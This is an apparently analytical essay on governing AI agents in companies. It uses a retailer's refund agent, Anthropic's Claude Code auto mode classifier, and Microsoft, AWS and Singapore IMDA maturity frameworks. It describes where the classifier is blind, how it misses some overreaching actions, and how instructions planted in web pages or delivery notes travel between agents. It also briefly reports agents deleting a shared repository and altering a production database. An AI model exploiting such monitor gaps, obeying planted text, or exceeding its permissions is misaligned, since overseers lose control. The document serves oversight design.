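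Before each payment, automatic checks compare the refund with the order. The amount must match what the customer paid for the item, the carrier must have recorded a loss or a return, and the item must not have been refunded already. Cheng and colleagues distinguish "hard" rules, which always block an action or send it to a person, from "soft" rules, which raise a warning that a model may weigh in context. A payment above a threshold falls under a hard rule. In their example of an email agent, a language model decides when to ask for approval. A refund limit doesn't need that judgement, so ordinary code should enforce it. If a check fails or returns no result, the refund goes to staff.

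The retailer can also make the action easier to undo. It found in rehearsals that it could cancel a payment within about an hour, so it now holds each unapproved refund for an hour before sending it to the bank. But it can't recall an email, and a reply might reveal another customer's order. Small refunds therefore go out with a fixed message containing only the order number and the amount, and staff still approve every other reply.

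Nobody approves anything at night, so an alert has to reach the person on call. The retailer sends one when the agent hits the hourly cap, when five refunds in a row fail a check, or when one card receives two refunds in a day. The stop needs a new setting that puts small refunds back under approval without switching off the agent. The team has to rehearse the stop again because payments now take a different path through the software.

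Until now, the team has learned how often the agent gets small refunds wrong from the corrections staff make when approving them. Once approval is removed, those corrections stop, and the team will mistake their absence for accuracy unless it reads a random sample of paid refunds every week.

### Trying the checks before relying on them

The retailer still has no record of the agent paying refunds alone. It can get some evidence by running the checks for a month while every refund still needs staff approval. Of 7,000 small refunds, the checks would have let 6,300 through, and staff changed or refused 11 of those. Staff added a few dollars to eight as an apology. The other three were claims for lost parcels from one household, whose address an experienced approver recognised. The team adds a limit on such claims per address. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both the staff and the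 checks missed, so the team also reads 200 of the refunds that both passed.

Feng and colleagues suggest something similar for test tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks with no help. If it falls short of a set success rate, a person approves or rejects its actions in the second round, gives advice in the third, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs to get there indicates how much autonomy it can handle. The method is only a sketch, but the retailer could easily try the first two rounds on its evaluation set.

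After the trial, the retailer writes down what the agent may do.

| Action class | Authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the orders of the customer who wrote | Acts alone, and staff read samples | Changes nothing, and the agent has no access to other customers' orders |
| Refund below 50 dollars to the card that paid, for a recorded loss or return | Acts within limits | Small, and the retailer can cancel it for an hour |
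| Refund of 50 dollars or more | Needs approval | One mistake can be expensive |
| Refund on a disputed order, whatever the sum | Needs approval | Rare, and the order record may not settle it |
| Refund to a different card | Staff only | A thief would ask for exactly this |
| Reply in the agent's own words | Needs approval | The retailer can't recall it |

### How Anthropic widened auto mode

Anthropic's step-by-step removal of approval requests from Claude Code, its programming agent, is well documented. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file change and command. Many users had found ways around this. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests altogether. Anthropic's internal incident log included an agent that deleted parts of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and others that tried to change a production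 database.

Auto mode replaces the person with a check by a second model, called a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. The company warned that some risky actions might still get through and advised people to use it in isolated environments. Anthropic added the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. In early June, customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft could opt in by changing a setting. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July.

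On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Users who had already set a different default kept it. Auto mode remained opt-in for Enterprise and API customers, which gave administrators time to evaluate it (Help Net Security, *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions*, 2026). From version 2.1.283, however, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider, except in organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

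These steps mostly extended auto mode to more people, and then to people who had not chosen it. Anthropic did not start with harmless commands and add riskier ones later. In terms of the four stages, it began with delegated action for a small group and then moved to wider use.

The record was also pooled across users. A developer who opened Claude Code for the first time on 14 August got an agent whose authority was based on tests and other people's sessions. That may be the only practical way to set a default for a product, but a company that buys an agent shouldn't treat the vendor's record as evidence of how the agent will handle the company's own refunds. Anthropic justified the new default with tests in which auto mode matched or outperformed human approval, but the announcement contains no thresholds set in advance.

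### What the classifier sees and when control returns

Many actions never reach the classifier. A command that a user or company has forbidden does not run in any mode. The agent can read and edit most files in its project folder without a check, because the developer can inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or sending data over a network, go to the classifier.

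The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's arguments might otherwise lead the classifier to treat a deletion as safe, and that an attacker could plant instructions for the classifier in a web page. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a database or made it up. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction.

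The check has two steps. A fast model call errs on the side of blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower call then reconsiders only the blocked actions, which lowers that figure to 0.4% but also lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's test, the full check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

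To consent to a dangerous action, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the consent normally covers that action only once. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of those actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Unattended runs are harder because there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic's early design ended such a run at either limit, but in later versions the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. For an agent that pays refunds overnight, the early design looks safer, since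 repeated blocks may mean somebody is manipulating the agent.

### Where three companies keep approval

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at three companies use auto mode. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, had already built his own substitute. It sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person. He now uses auto mode for all his programming. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out. Engineers at Nuro also forbid the most dangerous commands outright.

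Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, sends its agents' tool traffic through a system that restricts their permissions before auto mode applies. Chad Kunsman, an engineer there, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies every action himself. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. He attributes the company's confidence partly to its standard workflows and the usage data it collects.

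All three engineers stopped requiring approval for work they could inspect afterwards, but still required it for actions that would affect other people or live systems. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This supports classifying actions by their consequences, but the accounts are the vendor's own reports on satisfied customers and don't count the harmful actions that got through. In one Gusto team's analysis, about 10% of session transcripts contained a blocked action. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were right or what the classifier failed to block.

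### Easy records and hard cases

Suppose the retailer's agent pays 20,000 small refunds by itself and the weekly samples contain no serious error. If someone then suggests raising the limit to 100 dollars, and later to 200, this record is weak evidence for doing so, because nearly all of it consists of lost or returned clothes. Larger refunds more often involve damaged furniture, partial returns and planned fraud. Easy cases are common, so the record grows fastest where the agent needs the least scrutiny. Once customers notice that the retailer pays claims below 50 dollars without human review, some will also claim 49 dollars to avoid that review.

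Anthropic first recommended auto mode to people who were skipping approval altogether, and for tasks where the extra safety of approval wasn't worth the trouble. It conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully. Less than five months after the preview, auto mode became the default for careful reviewers too, unless they had chosen otherwise. Anthropic had improved the classifier and run new tests in the meantime, so it wasn't relying only on the early record. But it was now comparing auto mode with the average user's approval instead of with no checks, which still leaves out the careful reviewer.

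People who favour widening authority by class reply that a good record in one class doesn't justify authority in the next. The team should define classes by how much an agent's mistake would cost, whom it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. Refunds from 50 to 100 dollars then form a new class, whose record starts with the refunds of that size that staff have approved or refused and excludes the 20,000 smaller ones. Some classes, such as refunds to a different card, need no expansion criterion because the team never intends to delegate them.

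I find no better answer to the objection in these schemes, but it takes more work than it may seem.

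## Raising the whole organisation level by level

A team that runs one agent can define a class of actions, limit it and collect its record. Suppose that two years later the retailer has 14 agents in six teams. Support still runs the refund agent, the delivery team has an agent that follows up failed deliveries, and marketing, finance, purchasing and the warehouse have built their own. Each team can show a good record for its own agents. People who favour raising the whole organisation level by level argue that the failures to worry about now involve things no single team owns, such as a login shared by two agents or an agent that keeps running after its builder has left.

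IMDA added risks of this kind to its framework for agents in May 2026. In one example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain sum. IMDA also warns that testing each agent alone can't predict everything that several will do together. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists similar problems in *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes*, part of its guidance for companies with agents. Incidents drag on because nobody knows who is accountable for an agent, and a change to one agent breaks others that nobody had recorded as depending on it.

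### Two agents and one customer record

A husband and wife, both customers of the retailer, share an email address. They separate, and on Monday the wife asks support to write to her at a new one. The refund agent, which the support team has since allowed to update contact details, opens her record at 10:00. In the same minute, the delivery agent opens it to add a note about where the carrier should leave parcels. The refund agent saves the new email address at 10:01. The delivery agent saves its note at 10:02, but this overwrites the whole record with the 10:00 version and restores the old address. On Tuesday, the refund agent pays her 30 dollars and sends the order number and the amount to an inbox that her husband still reads. The retailer has revealed one customer's order to another, which is on its list of serious errors.

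Neither team can find a mistake in its own agent. Both traces end in a successful save, and both agents had passed their evaluation sets, which never include a second agent. Both teams connect to the customer database through the same account, so its log appears to show one user changing the record twice. The support team spends a day looking for a fault in the refund agent. The team's on-call engineer can stop that agent but not the other one.

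Ordinary software engineering can fix part of the problem. The database can reject an agent's update if the record has changed since the agent read it, and require the agent to read it again. Programmers have used such checks for decades, but they matter more for agents than for most software because an agent may spend minutes on other steps between reading a record and saving it.

However, the check can't settle a disagreement. A month later, another customer tells support that he has moved. The delivery agent notices that his last six parcels reached the old address and changes it back, as its team intended. He complains, the refund agent corrects the address, and the delivery agent reverses the correction. Someone has to decide whether to trust the customer or the carrier's records, and neither team can make that decision for the other. The retailer therefore makes the head of customer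 data the owner of the customer record. She decides that only the refund agent may change names and addresses, and that the delivery agent may write only in the delivery notes. The two agents also get separate accounts. Neither team would have arrived at these rules by building a longer track record for its own agent.

### Microsoft's five levels and five pillars

A company can use a maturity model to look for such gaps before an incident exposes them. Microsoft's *Agentic AI adoption maturity model* borrows from the Capability Maturity Model, including the names of the first three levels. Microsoft numbers its levels from 100 to 500 and applies them separately to five pillars. The AI strategy and experience pillar covers whether agent projects serve the company's aims and have a sponsor. The business strategy pillar covers how the company redesigns work and measures results. The other pillars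 are AI governance and security, technology and data, and organisation and culture.

The table condenses two of the pillars, from Microsoft's *Pillar 3* and Microsoft's *Pillar 5*.

| Level | Governance, security and operations | Organisation and culture | Main steps to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, Initial | No standards, owners or monitoring; users stumble on the problems | Isolated pilots with little or no sponsorship | Decide who may create and publish agents, name an owner for each, start logging, write an incident procedure |
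| 200, Repeatable | Written rules that teams follow unevenly; support depends on a few people | Adoption depends on enthusiasts | Publish a baseline for identity, data and monitoring; sort agents by the damage they could do; define roles |
| 300, Defined | Enforced rules, a central register, different requirements for each class of agent | A central team sets standards and other teams build | Automate checks and alerts; let teams approve low-risk agents within limits |
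| 400, Capable | Partly automated governance; a council reviews and monitors agents | Agents are part of normal work, and incentives reward responsible use | Track incidents and reliability; revise standards after near misses |
| 500, Efficient | Rules adapt to use and risk; systems repair many faults themselves | Good ideas from staff spread quickly, with controls | Keep reassessing classes and controls |

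Moving from level 100 to 200 gives each agent someone who is accountable for it. At level 300, software or a required review enforces the rules, so they no longer depend on diligent individuals. At level 400, the central team returns some decisions to individual teams, so a team with a low-risk agent no longer has to wait for a committee. Level 500 is the hardest to verify because "predictive" risk analysis and "self-healing" systems are aims, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a company has reached them.

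Microsoft also describes a typical way companies go wrong at each level. At 200, adoption may stall when the enthusiasts leave or burn out. At 300, the central team may write standards that don't fit the work of the people who have to follow them. At 400, a company may automate so many controls that its staff no longer understand them well enough to fix them.

### The AWS levels for an agent's life

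AWS applies five levels more narrowly, to how a company starts, changes and stops its agents. At level 1 (Initial), someone in marketing can put an agent straight into production without naming an owner. At level 2 (Emerging), the company has documented the stages of an agent's life, most teams follow them, and each team lists its own agents. Nobody can see agents across teams yet, so the refund and delivery agents would still have collided.

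At level 3 (Defined), all teams use the same stages, with a check before each transition. They test how the agent behaves as well as whether its code runs, release new versions gradually and begin to share a catalogue. The company holds its first quarterly reviews of all its agents. At level 4 (Proactive), a drop in accuracy automatically blocks a release, and an alarm can trigger a return to the previous version. Teams also receive notice of changes to agents that their own agents depend on. At level 5 (Optimized), the company checks a map of dependencies before changing any agent, and regularly merges or retires agents based on their measured value.

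A company that followed this order would do some things far too late. AWS first mentions an emergency stop at level 4, as part of fully automated transitions, but the refund agent needed one in its first week. The retailer needed to know which agents write to the customer record as soon as there were two of them. The levels are a better guide to how thoroughly to do something than to when to start. AWS also names its own products in its descriptions of levels 3 and 4, so a company that follows the wording literally may end up buying them.

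### Picking the next step

Microsoft advises against adding up the scores for the five pillars. In its *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model*, the assessor rates each pillar on evidence of what is consistently true, not on isolated examples or plans. The refund team stores every trace and has alerts and thresholds, which belong at level 300 or above. But three of the retailer's six teams store no traces, so the retailer's governance and security pillar is at level 200.

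The company then plots its level for each of the five pillars on a radar chart, where weak pillars sit closer to the centre. It picks one or two weak pillars, raises each by one level and assesses itself again as its use of agents changes. This resembles the continuous route in CMMI, but with five broad pillars instead of 22 process areas.

Not every company needs to reach 500. For a company that gives all its employees an AI assistant, Microsoft's *Agentic Transformation Patterns* sets a target of 300 for organisation and culture but only 200 for governance and security. Microsoft reasons that changing everyone's working habits is harder than installing the technology. For agents that deal with customers, it identifies governance and security as the likely weak point. The retailer decides to raise that pillar from 200 to 300 and leave the others where they are for now.

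### The register and the agent's own identity

The retailer starts with a register of agents. The entry for the delivery agent shows how much it needs to contain.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Follows up failed deliveries |
| Class | Departmental, changes customer data |
| Business owner | Head of delivery |
| Who may stop it | On-call engineers in delivery and support |
| Identity | Its own account; credentials expire after 90 days |
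| Reads | Orders, carrier records, postal addresses |
| Changes | Delivery notes only |
| Calls | No other agent |
| Called by | Refund agent, for delivery status |
| Version and last evaluation | Version 12, passed on 3 March |
| Status | In production, next review in June |

Microsoft divides ownership of an agent between two people. A business owner is responsible for its purpose and results, while an operations lead decides when to pause it, return to an earlier version or retire it. The split makes sense because the business owner will want to keep a useful agent running. The register has to make clear that the operations lead can stop the agent without the business owner's consent.

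People forget to fill in registers, so the retailer issues credentials only to agents that have an entry. An unregistered agent can't log in to the customer database. IMDA similarly recommends one central system that issues and tracks every agent's identity and permissions. Controlling credentials won't catch agents that employees run under their own logins, so the retailer has to look for those in its model bills and access logs. Microsoft's minimum requirements for agents inside its own company include an inventory, activity logs, lifecycle management and isolation. Microsoft also advises customers to place agents under the leaders who already govern their cloud systems, because a parallel structure would make it unclear who decides.

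Each agent needs its own identity, so that a log entry can be traced to one agent. IMDA also wants each identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and wants a record of whether the agent was acting for itself or for a particular user. Permissions should be narrow and temporary, and an agent should not be able to pass them on.

The tools for this are incomplete. Most login systems are designed for individual people with fixed permissions, while an agent may work for twenty people with different rights, or start other agents. IMDA points to possible remedies, including an agent identity framework that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed. The retailer can manage without them if each agent has a separate account and a short list of permissions.

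### Common release gates

With the register in place, the retailer can set the same conditions for every release. An agent that changes customer data or moves money must have a complete register entry, its own account and a rehearsed procedure for stopping it. The exact version due for release must have passed the agent's evaluation set. It must also pass a shared test in which the refund and delivery agents work on one customer's record at the same time. The head of customer data maintains that test because neither agent's team has much reason to.

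An agent that summarises meetings needs only the entry and the account. Microsoft warns that uniformly strict controls lead employees with harmless uses to turn to tools the company doesn't know about, while uniformly loose controls leave important agents with too little scrutiny.

The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, divides agents into five levels by how much they can do alone. The lowest get a short review, the middle ones need an impact assessment, and the highest go to the company's architects and sometimes to further testing. MSD is also building a control that enforces its policies while agents run, and it won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that control is in place. By default, agents that come with a supplier's software may act only within that supplier's products. MSD is therefore widening the authority of individual agents while raising the maturity of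 the whole organisation, which suggests that the two views are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes claim.

### Agents that call other agents

Suppose the marketing agent sends a customer an expired discount code and asks the refund agent to pay her 20 dollars in compensation. The marketing agent has no authority to pay refunds. If the refund agent paid because another agent asked, every agent that can message it could move money. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people can't give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the retailer applies this between agents too. The refund agent therefore treats the request like a customer's claim. It finds no recorded loss or return, so the request goes to staff.

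Limits that worked for one agent can also fail when there are two. The retailer allows one refund per order without approval, but only the refund agent's software enforces that rule. A new agent for furniture returns can also pay up to 50 dollars, so a customer who writes to both could get 100. The retailer moves the rule and the daily cap into the payment system, which can count both agents' payments together. It also bars an agent from calling other agents when another agent has called it, because two agents that keep asking each other for confirmation could run all night.

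Planted instructions can also travel between agents. A customer might write in the delivery notes that the next agent to read them should change the address on the order. The refund agent ignores this but copies it into its case summary, which the delivery agent reads as the retailer's own text. IMDA recommends "taint tracing", or mapping every route by which untrusted text could move through the system, and refers readers to draft guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The retailer's map would show that the delivery agent must treat case summaries as untrusted, just like customers' messages.

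### Reviewing and retiring agents

At the first quarterly review, the retailer discovers that finance and purchasing have each built an agent that matches invoices to orders. AWS recommends choosing between duplicate agents by their use, cost and value to the business, since each team will prefer its own. Purchasing's agent costs half as much per invoice as finance's and makes no more errors, so finance gives up its version.

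When the reviewers compare the register with the accounts in the customer database, they find a fifteenth agent. Marketing built it to hand out discount codes last December. The person who built it left in March, but the agent still starts every night with permission to read every customer's record. Nobody had noticed it because it had caused no problems. Anyone who obtained its credentials could copy the whole customer list.

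Switching the agent off at once might break something else. According to the logs, the refund agent uses it to check whether a discount code is genuine, so the support team first moves the codes into an ordinary table. Marketing then stops new runs and suspends the account for two weeks in case another dependency turns up. An engineer then revokes the credentials, including a copy in a scheduled job, and tries to log in to confirm that they no longer work. The entry stays in the register, marked as retired, because a customer may still complain about something the agent did.

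### What official guidance asks of deployers

Singapore launched its governance framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. A statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance for companies that deploy agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The revision covers the risks of several agents working together and adds advice on managing changes, since a small change can have large effects in a complex system.

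IMDA asks deployers to limit the risks before starting, keep people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need. It also suggests how to divide accountability. Senior managers would decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams would build, test and monitor the agents. Security teams would set the minimum protections and attack the agents to find weaknesses, and users would follow the rules and report problems.

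PwC Singapore, another of the case studies, applied such a division to an agent system that drafts reports. A "use case owner" is responsible for whether the system is suitable, a risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for changes in the underlying model, and anyone who uses a draft must check it first. If a draft contains an invented figure, the company knows who should have caught it and who should find out why it appeared.

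An organisation that buys an agent is still responsible for it. IMDA tells deployers to settle security and data protection in the contract, and to ask suppliers for a separate identity for each agent and a log of its actions. If the supplier can't provide these, the deployer should find another solution or reduce what the agent may access.

IMDA recommends using several narrow agents rather than one with unrestricted access, but it also warns against "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. A company that follows the first recommendation will need its register sooner.

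Little research shows whether the guidance works. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents, most conceptual or legal. They describe Singapore's framework as apparently the only formal one devoted to agentic AI, but they searched academic databases for work up to 2025, which is not a reliable way to find government guidance. IMDA's case studies are companies' accounts of their own practice.

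In the EU, some deployers will also have legal duties. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand it, intervene and override it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) still gives the earlier start date of August 2026.

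### What Microsoft reports from its customers

Microsoft's *From Pilots to Programs* (October 2026), by Aamer Kaleem, draws on more than 1,000 customer engagements to explain why companies get stuck after a pilot. Kaleem writes that the main constraint is more often the operating model (who owns an agent, who makes the decisions and how business and IT staff work together) than the technology. In the companies that stalled, pilots had no route into production, IT ran the project alone, or nobody could say what the agent was supposed to change. In some, every request had to wait for a review board, so more governance can be part of the problem.

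Kaleem's account is useful because his team has watched many attempts, but he presents it as their experience, not as a controlled comparison. The customers had all chosen to work with Microsoft, which sells the tools for building and managing agents. A company whose agents stalled because the product was poor might also have given a different explanation to someone other than the vendor.

Kaleem also cites two Microsoft surveys. The first covered 20,000 people who use AI at work. Organisational factors, such as culture and support from managers, accounted for more than twice as much of the impact they reported from AI as individual factors did. This survey covered AI at work in general, not only agents. The second covered 500 large organisations in September 2025. Only 31% of respondents strongly agreed that their organisation had a unified approach to AI, and 32% that it had accountable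 executive sponsors. Security and governance generally scored higher than the other pillars, so Kaleem concludes that companies need stronger strategy.

His evidence is about whether agents reach production and prove useful. It supports the claim that shared arrangements help a company use more agents, but it gives little indication of whether they would help the retailer send fewer refunds to the wrong person.

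### What a level can hide

Telukunta and colleagues complain that existing maturity models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them. A retailer with a full register, a monthly council and a training course could claim level 300 even if nobody acts on any of it. Microsoft calls this danger "governance theater" and expects it at level 200. It recommends measuring whether governance reduces risk, but a company needs a way to do that. One option is to replace each description with a test. To check whether every agent has an owner, someone at the retailer can pick three agents on a Saturday night and time how long it takes to get each one stopped.

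Companies also tend to rate themselves highly. Microsoft's *Agent Readiness*, the report on the survey of 500 organisations, notes that its findings are self-reported. The respondents made or influenced decisions, so some were in effect assessing their own work. Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 public deployments themselves, and all fell into the lowest band of their scale. Their scale and sample differ from Microsoft's, and scores from public sources may be too low because companies rarely publish their internal controls. A company can get a fairer result by having another team assess each team's practices and accept only what it can see working.

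The third objection is that a high level can hide one weak practice. Microsoft's advice against a single score helps, but each pillar still combines several practices. The governance and security pillar includes incident response, monitoring, ethics and access control. A company that does most of these well could rate itself at 400 while two of its agents still share a login. The Capability Maturity Model was stricter, because a single unmet goal kept an organisation at the level below.

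Telukunta and colleagues propose an index in which the weakest area carries more than half the weight. Suppose a company scores 4, 4, 4 and 1 in four areas. Its average is 3.25, but if the weakest area gets 60% of the weight and the average gets the rest (weights chosen here for illustration), the score is 1.9. Raising one of the strong areas to 5 would lift the score only to 2.0, while raising the weak one to 2 would lift it to 2.6. The index therefore favours spending on the weakest area. Telukunta and colleagues say that existing models, including Microsoft's, average their scores. This is unfair to Microsoft, which tells users not to produce a single score.

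### Controls that suit one agent but not twenty

One criticism in the CASE paper is that maturity models don't assess whether a control suits the scale of the problem. Telukunta and colleagues distinguish four scales and take a method for each from an older discipline. For one agent, they use control theory, which compares what a system does with what it should do and corrects the difference. For groups of agents, they use the study of complex systems, where simple parts can produce behaviour that none of them has alone. For people supervising agents, they use cybernetics, and for a whole fleet, they use the methods that engineers use to keep large online services running.

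In the customer record example, the retailer could have spent a year improving the refund agent's checks, and would have climbed a level, without preventing the email from reaching the wrong inbox. The checks work at the first scale, but the fault was at the second.

At the third scale, the paper relies on the "law of requisite variety", which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Under this law, a supervisor can keep a system within bounds only if the supervisor's range of responses matches the range of disturbances. Telukunta and colleagues turn this into a condition: the variety that people can handle, multiplied by the help they get from tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. For example, two people on call who can handle ten kinds of trouble may cope with fifty if monitoring software sorts the fifty into those ten. The condition is hard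 to test because nobody knows in advance how many kinds of trouble 14 agents can cause.

The paper also warns that automating releases makes supervision harder, because new agents arrive faster than people can learn how they interact. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents: five agents form 10 pairs, 14 form 91 and 20 form 190. But AWS expects governance work at its highest level to grow more slowly than the number of agents. Both can be right if most pairs don't interact. For example, the retailer's meeting summariser and its delivery agent share no data, so no one needs to supervise interactions between them.

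Telukunta and colleagues offer some evidence that interactions matter in practice. By their count, 82% of documented failures of agents in production involved more than one of the four scales, and none of 22 tools fully covered the behaviour of groups. But they were applying categories they had devised themselves, and because the four layers overlap, a serious failure is likely to touch two of them. The categories used by Microsoft and AWS are also untested, as are those in the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, whose support comes from a simulation.

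A company can use the framework's question without adopting the whole framework. For each control on its list, the retailer can ask whether it acts on one agent, on several that share a system, on the people who supervise them or on all releases. Most act on one agent. The exceptions include the ban on chains of calls, the database check, the shared test and the common payment cap. The retailer needs the last three because several agents can change the same systems. It could add more controls of this kind or let fewer agents change those systems.

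## Keeping agents on bounded tasks

If agents can't change the customer record, the retailer doesn't need a rule about whose agent's changes take priority. Some people conclude that most teams should stop well before the many-agent stage, and often before delegated action. They would have each team keep its agent on a narrow task whose results someone can check, and work on doing that task better.

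### Why more autonomy may not be worth having

The retailer wants customers to get the right refund quickly and cheaply, and autonomy is useful only as far as it helps with that. Letting the agent pay small refunds on its own saves staff most of the twelve hours a day they spent on approvals. But as long as the agent has this authority, the retailer has to maintain the caps, alerts and other controls that replaced the approver. For a task that comes up ten times a day, such controls would probably cost more than the approvals they replace.

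Ranking teams by how much authority their agents have also makes the highest level look like the goal. A team whose agent has needed approval for two years appears stuck, even if the agent now makes a third as many mistakes. Autonomy is a poor measure of that progress, just as the amount of money an accountant can move without a second signature is a poor measure of her work.

A capable model also doesn't guarantee that anybody benefits. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day trial of an agent by robotics developers. Earlier work by the same researchers had shown that a language model could perform key steps of the developers' tasks, but the developers didn't benefit from this ability when they used the agent. They were still learning the tool, so they might have done better after a month.

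*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) recommends judging maturity by class of task. Routine, well-specified changes may suit heavy automation, while ambiguous or safety-critical work needs closer supervision. By that standard, a team could be as mature as its work allows even if a person still approves everything its agent does.

### What 12 companies run in production

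Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, a group led from Chalmers University of Technology, studied how far companies had got with agents in software development and what was holding them back. They interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies, seven of which had more than 1,000 employees. Two of the researchers had already drawn up a five-level framework from earlier interviews, and the group added a level 0 for employees who use AI tools on their own initiative. They assigned each company a level based on the most advanced practice its participants reported as part of production work, excluding experiments.

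| Level | What it means | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Individual use | Employees use AI tools that the company has not provided | 0 |
| 1, AI assistants | The company provides tools that help with code, debugging and documentation | 7 |
| 2, Task agents | Agents are responsible for specific, bounded tasks | 4 |
| 3, Collaborative AI | Agents pass subtasks to one another across phases of development, and people direct them | 1 |
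| 4, System builders | Agents produce complete software from a general description | 0 |
| 5, Self-optimizing AI | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software by themselves | 0 |

At level 1, two participants said that on some complex or unusual tasks, they could write the code themselves faster than they could check generated code line by line. The level 2 companies used agents for work such as code review and fault analysis. One of them, which operates under safety regulation, required two people to evaluate code reviews. The level 3 company ran groups of agents in cloud services for its clients. It had a single cloud platform and little old software to work around, but people still had to judge whether the output made sense.

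Four of the 12 companies had experiments that went beyond what they used in production. The safety-regulated company had built a group of agents that breaks down malfunction scenarios, rates their severity and produces a table of requirements. But a tool for safety work needs documented limits on its behaviour, and the company could not provide these for a system whose output varies. Another company did use several agents for the bounded task of reviewing code, and reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. It kept broader, end-to-end automation of development out of production.

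### Why the researchers blame verification

Four barriers kept coming up in the interviews. The relevant information was often too much for an agent to take in, or scattered across documents that different departments maintained. Models did poorly on proprietary material, such as in-house programming languages, because their training data contained little of it. Their output varied between runs, which made it hard to certify. Confidentiality rules often required companies to keep data on their premises, where they had to use smaller, weaker models.

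Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues argue that these barriers make it hard for a company to tell whether an output is acceptable. An agent given only some of the documents may write code that runs well but breaks a rule in a document it never received. Supplying the document helps, but someone still has to confirm that the code does what the company intended. Compilers and tests catch some faults but can't confirm this. People in these companies confirm it themselves, but they can read only so much. The researchers call the result a "capability–deployment verification gap", because the companies' agents could do more than anyone could verify.

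The retailer has the same problem in a milder form. Its database can show that a customer paid 20 dollars for a shirt, but not whether the carrier or the customer scratched a table.

The study relied on participants' own accounts, and four of the large companies had only one participant each. Recruitment through professional networks favoured people who already knew about AI, and all the work was software development. Companies in Software Center, a research partnership, paid for part of the study. More importantly, the interviews show that companies keep agents on bounded tasks, but not that they do better as a result. Some companies may keep to bounded tasks simply because they started late.

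*Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development and found that only 13 had tested their agents in industrial settings. Agents were most advanced in work such as testing and deployment, where running the software shows whether the result is right. For earlier work, such as deciding what the software should do, almost all the agents were academic prototypes. Companies that ran into trouble tended to confine their agents to bounded spaces where they could verify the results. The review agrees with the interviews, but the same three researchers conducted both, so it isn't independent confirmation.

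### How far deployed agents go before a person steps in

Pan and colleagues found tight bounds in a wider range of fields, including finance and healthcare. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. The survey received 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilots. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. The refund agent takes about five steps on a simple complaint.

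In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. The one team that let its agent explore freely confined it to an isolated copy of its systems, with automated checks before anything reached production. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live systems and writes a report with a plan, which engineers carry out.

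People also did much of the evaluation. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge paired it with human reviewers. The judge rated its confidence in each output, and experts read the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest. The retailer could do the same for replies the agent writes in its own words, which can't be checked against a database.

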